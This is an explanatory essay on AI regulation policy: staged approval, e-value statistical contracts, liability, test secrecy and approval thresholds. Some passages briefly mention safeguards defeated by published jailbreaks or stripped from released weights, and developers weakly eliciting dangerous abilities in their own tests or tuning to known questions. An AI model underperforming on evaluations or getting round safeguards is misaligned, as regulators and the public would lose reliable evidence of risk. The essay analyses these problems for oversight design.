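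Waymo has driven 271 million miles, close to the 275 million needed to assess its death rate, but only because regulators let it carry passengers before anyone could know that rate. Crashes and injuries are common enough to measure much sooner. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a few million miles without failures would be enough.

The rule of three assumes that somebody would have noticed any harm. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises researchers who find no harmful events to ask how thoroughly and for how long anyone looked. If users report only one harmful event in ten, the regulator needs 300,000 uses without a report instead of 30,000.

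The uses must also be independent and resemble the uses that matter. Thirty thousand harmless conversations with a chatbot are weak evidence of what will happen after someone publishes a way around its safeguards, because thousands of people may then use the same trick. If only 600 of a car's 30,000 trips pass a construction zone, the upper bound for construction zones is one in 200.

The same selection effect can occur at this stage. Suppose 95% of the systems on limited release cause harm slightly more often than the limit of one in 10,000 uses, and the other 5% never do. If the regulator expands every system that completes 30,000 harmless uses, all the safe systems and about 5% of the risky ones will pass, so nearly half of the expanded systems will be over the limit. Monitoring therefore has to continue after expansion.

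### Where staged approval fails

Staged approval suits harms that are frequent, limited and quickly visible, such as missed diagnoses or deleted files. But a regulator can't wait for the first catastrophe. Even a million harmless uses leave an upper bound of three in a million on the risk per use, which may be far too high for a model with a billion users.

A small release also reduces some dangers more than others. If a faulty medical system goes to 1% of hospitals, it harms about 1% as many patients as a full release would. But a criminal who wants help with a cyberattack needs only one account, so the developer has to limit the number of first users and choose them carefully. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, give the example of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026.

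Nobody can recall an AI model's weights once people have downloaded them. In Guerreiro and colleagues' economic model, a trial is worth its risks only because the regulator can withdraw the system afterwards. If release is irreversible, the best policy is to allow it when the expected benefit exceeds the expected harm and forbid it otherwise. A developer could still offer the AI model through its own servers before releasing the weights. That would reveal some failures, but not what people could do with the model after removing its safeguards.

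Frequent updates also keep the upper bound high. If a developer replaces its system every month and each version gets 5,000 uses, the bound never falls below about one in 1,700. For the same reason, Waymo's 271 million miles are limited evidence about its current software.

### Statistical contracts

Staged approval limits the harm from a bad system after its developer has applied, whereas a *statistical contract* is meant to make applying with a bad system unprofitable. *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2024) proposes a version in which the regulator publishes a set of rules for turning test results into a licence. The developer picks a rule, pays for the test and receives a licence that caps its profit, with a higher cap for stronger evidence. The rules must ensure that a developer with a bad product can't expect to earn more than it paid for the test.

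These rules use *e-values*. *Hypothesis Testing with E-values* (Ramdas and Wang, 2025) defines an e-value as a non-negative test statistic whose expected value is at most one if the hypothesis being tested is true. Here the hypothesis is that the product is bad, so a large e-value is evidence that it is good. Bates and colleagues prove that a contract deters developers who know their product is bad exactly when every licence equals the entry cost multiplied by an e-value. They also prove that only such contracts give the regulator the best worst-case result when it has no idea how many applicants are bad.

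The X-ray system provides an example. The regulator wants a miss rate below 5%, and the test covers 400 collapsed lungs. The e-value starts at 1. Each time the system catches a collapsed lung, the regulator multiplies the e-value by 0.975/0.95, or about 1.026. Each time the system misses one, it multiplies by 0.025/0.05, or 0.5. These factors compare how likely each result is at a miss rate of 2.5% and at 5%. If the true miss rate is 5%, the average factor is

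0.95 × (0.975/0.95) + 0.05 × 0.5 = 1

The cases are independent, so the final e-value also averages 1. It averages less for a worse system. The table shows the resulting licences if the test costs the developer $2 million.

| Misses in 400 cases | E-value | Most the developer may earn |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.02 | $37,000 |
| 16 | 0.33 | $660,000 |
| 12 | 5.8 | $12 million |
| 10 | 25 | $49 million |
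| 8 | 103 | $207 million |

The developer in the original example won approval with 16 misses, but under this contract that result would earn back only a third of its costs. A developer that knows its system misses 6% of cases can expect a licence worth about $240,000, so it would lose money on average by applying. If the true rate is 4%, the licence's expected value is about $16 million, but most of that comes from a few lucky results, and the developer would lose money more often than not.

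As in Tetenov's model, an ordinary pass mark stops deterring bad applicants once approval is valuable enough. Bates and colleagues considered a company that spends $50 million on trials of a placebo. If the FDA requires two successful trials, the company expects to lose $44 million when approval would bring a profit of $10 billion, but to gain $13 million when the profit would be $100 billion. If one success in two trials is enough, it expects to gain $444 million even when the profit would be $10 billion. A capped licence still deters such applicants however large the market is.

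*Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas, 2026) extends these contracts to trials that a developer can stop at any time. It uses an e-value that is updated as results arrive. If the product is bad, the chance that the e-value ever reaches a level *a* is at most 1/*a*, however long the trial lasts. A reward of *r* at that level therefore costs the regulator at most *r*/*a* on average. The contract deters bad products as long as these average costs add up to no more than the entry cost.

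For an entry cost of $10 million, the regulator could offer a licence worth $20 million when the evidence reaches 10, a further $300 million at 100 and a further $5 billion at 1,000. The expected costs are at most $2 million, $3 million and $5 million, which add up to the $10 million entry cost. Each reward could be the next step in a staged approval. The developer can check its results as often as it likes, as long as it counts all of them. However, Chugg and colleagues assume that the regulator can't take back rewards already given, so it would need a separate power to withdraw a system that later proves dangerous.

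For AI, the cap could limit the number of users, revenue or time on the market. Profit is hard to cap because a company can move it between products. The FDA does not cap profits on the drugs it approves. A limit on users would be easier to enforce and would also reduce any harm that grows with use.

There are several reasons to doubt that such a contract would work well for frontier models:

- The developer may gain in ways that the licence doesn't cover. A company might accept a loss on the licence if approval raises its share price or lets it use the model for its own research.
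- Bates and colleagues assume that the developer can't secretly influence the result. A developer that runs its own test can elicit dangerous abilities weakly, so an independent tester would have to produce the evidence.
- Developers who wrongly believe their system is safe will still apply. The contract limits what they earn on average, but a few will get large licences by luck.
- A model with a small licence can still contribute to a catastrophe.

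The contract is more promising for products such as medical software, where testers can count failures and harm rises with sales.

### Liability instead of approval

A government could let developers release AI systems without approval and make them pay for any harm. Developers who expect to pay the full cost of that harm have a reason to estimate risk accurately.

In a model by Guerreiro and colleagues, a developer can release an AI system to everyone or try it on a limited number of users first. The system may harm people who don't use it. If the developer and the regulator agree about the risk, full liability leads the developer to make the best choices for society. If the developer is more optimistic than the regulator, it releases the system too widely.

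Suppose a release would earn $200 million but might cause $50 billion of harm, which the company could pay for. The regulator puts the chance of this harm at 1%, so it expects a loss of $500 million. The developer puts it at 0.1%, expects to pay $50 million and releases the system. The developer believes its estimate, so the threat of a lawsuit doesn't correct the mistake. The winner's curse makes such optimism likely even in an honest company.

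A tax on expected harm, paid before release, does not solve the problem either. The regulator would have to know the developer's beliefs to set it correctly, and developers could lower their tax by pretending to be more pessimistic than they are. The best policy in the model doesn't require the regulator to know those beliefs. When the risk is uncertain enough, the regulator limits the first release, then approves or withdraws the system depending on what happens.

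This result depends on whose estimate is right. Guerreiro and colleagues judge every policy by the regulator's beliefs and assume developers are never more pessimistic than the regulator. If the regulator exaggerates the danger, the same policy keeps useful systems off the market. They also assume the trial produces public information, which a developer can't distort. They acknowledge that liability works well when developers know much more than regulators and the two sides mostly agree about the risk.

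Liability has a second weakness, even if everyone agrees on the risk, because a company can lose only what it has. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage, and the company that made it is worth $10 billion. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the company's own expected loss is only $100 million, so it will release the model for a profit of $200 million. Guerreiro and colleagues find that staged approval still works in this situation because it doesn't depend on the company's ability to pay.

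The government could require insurance, so that developers pay for the risk in advance. But Guerreiro and colleagues note that major insurers have tried to exclude AI from corporate policies. Insurers also have limited funds. And a developer that takes the cheapest of several offers will usually buy from the insurer that underestimated the risk most.

Courts may also struggle to determine which model caused a harm. If a hacker used three chatbots, each developer can blame the others. Liability therefore works best for harms that are easy to trace and small enough for the company to pay for.

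### Should the threshold and the tests be public?

In September 2026, more than 25 organisations from the political left and right asked the White House to publish its framework for reviewing frontier models. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that officials had previewed the framework with selected companies and largely left out smaller and open-source developers. The coalition argued that secrecy helps the biggest companies while everyone else has to work without knowing what the framework contains.

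The best argument for secrecy is that developers tune their systems to tests they know. Suppose half of a 400-scan test is public, and a developer fixes every miss on those 200 scans without improving the system in general. If the system's true miss rate is 6%, it will miss about 12 of the secret scans and none of the public ones. Its measured miss rate across all 400 scans will be about 3%, and it will pass easily. The regulator can detect this by comparing the miss rates on the two halves, but only if it has kept one half secret.

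This is a reason to hide the questions, not the threshold. A developer that doesn't know the threshold can still repeat its tests and submit the lowest result. Hiding the threshold also weakens deterrence, because a developer can't calculate that a bad system will lose money unless it knows the rules, which statistical contracts require the regulator to announce in advance. Without a published threshold, outsiders can't check whether officials treated two companies equally or changed the standard after seeing a result.

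A regulator can publish the limit, the methods and the rule for combining results, but draw new questions for each test and publish the old ones after retiring them. Questions about weapons or unpatched software flaws may have to stay secret permanently, but an independent body could check them. Showing the rules to a few favoured companies is worse than either full secrecy or publication, because those companies can tune their systems to the rules while the public still can't scrutinise them.

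### When a stricter limit does more harm than good

Every approval threshold trades false approvals for false refusals. Suppose a false approval costs society *A* and a false refusal costs *B*. If a system has a probability *q* of exceeding the limit, approving it has an expected cost of qA, and refusing it has an expected cost of (1 − q)B. The regulator should approve the system when

q < B/(A + B)

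If wrongly approving a system is as bad as wrongly rejecting one, the regulator should approve any system that is more likely than not to be within the limit. If a wrong approval is nine times as bad, the regulator should approve only when the chance of exceeding the limit is below 10%.

The next table applies this to the threshold model, with an average log risk of −3, *t* = *s* = 1 and a limit of −4 for true risk. It shows the errors per 1,000 applicants as the regulator tightens the threshold for the estimate.

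| Threshold | False approvals | False refusals | Extra false refusals per false approval avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 132 | 51 | – |
| −5 | 27 | 107 | 0.5 |
| −6 | 2.6 | 144 | 1.6 |
| −7 | 0.1 | 156 | 4.8 |

Tightening the threshold from −4 to −5 is worthwhile unless a false refusal is about twice as harmful as a false approval. After that, each step adds less safety, with more false refusals for each false approval it prevents. If a false approval is twice as harmful as a false refusal, the regulator should tighten the threshold to −6, but going on to −7 would do more harm than good. At −7 the regulator refuses 156 of the 159 acceptable systems, which is almost a ban.

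Halving the test error while keeping the threshold at −4 would cut false approvals from 132 to 61 and false refusals from 51 to 35. Before tightening a threshold, a regulator should therefore ask whether the same effort would produce better evidence.

The calculation treats all false approvals as equally harmful, although a system slightly over the limit does much less harm than one a hundred times over it. For a model that might cause a catastrophe, *A* could be thousands of times larger than *B*, and a near-ban could be justified until tests improve. For the X-ray system, *A* and *B* may be close, because patients also suffer when a radiologist misses a collapsed lung that the software would have caught.

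Refusing to approve an AI system can do great harm, as the example of driverless cars shows. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) compares two possible futures. In one, Americans can buy driverless cars from 2020, when the cars are 10% safer than the average human driver. In the other, regulators wait until 2040, when the cars are almost perfect. The early cars save an estimated 1.1 million lives by 2070, and the later ones 580,000. Early introduction saved more lives in the long run in all 500 of the study's scenarios.

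Much of this advantage comes from the assumption that cars improve faster when more of them are on the road. The researchers also warn that a public backlash after a crash could halt the industry. One of them, Nidhi Kalra, was married to the co-founder of a robotics company that developed driverless vehicles, but RAND says that neither he nor his companies influenced the work.

The comparison also assumes that the 10% safety advantage is known. A regulator would have only an estimate, and if approved cars typically turn out 20% more dangerous than estimated, a car that looks 10% safer than a human driver would typically be 8% more dangerous than one. The case for early approval is therefore stronger if the first release is small enough for the regulator to discover the error and reverse the release.
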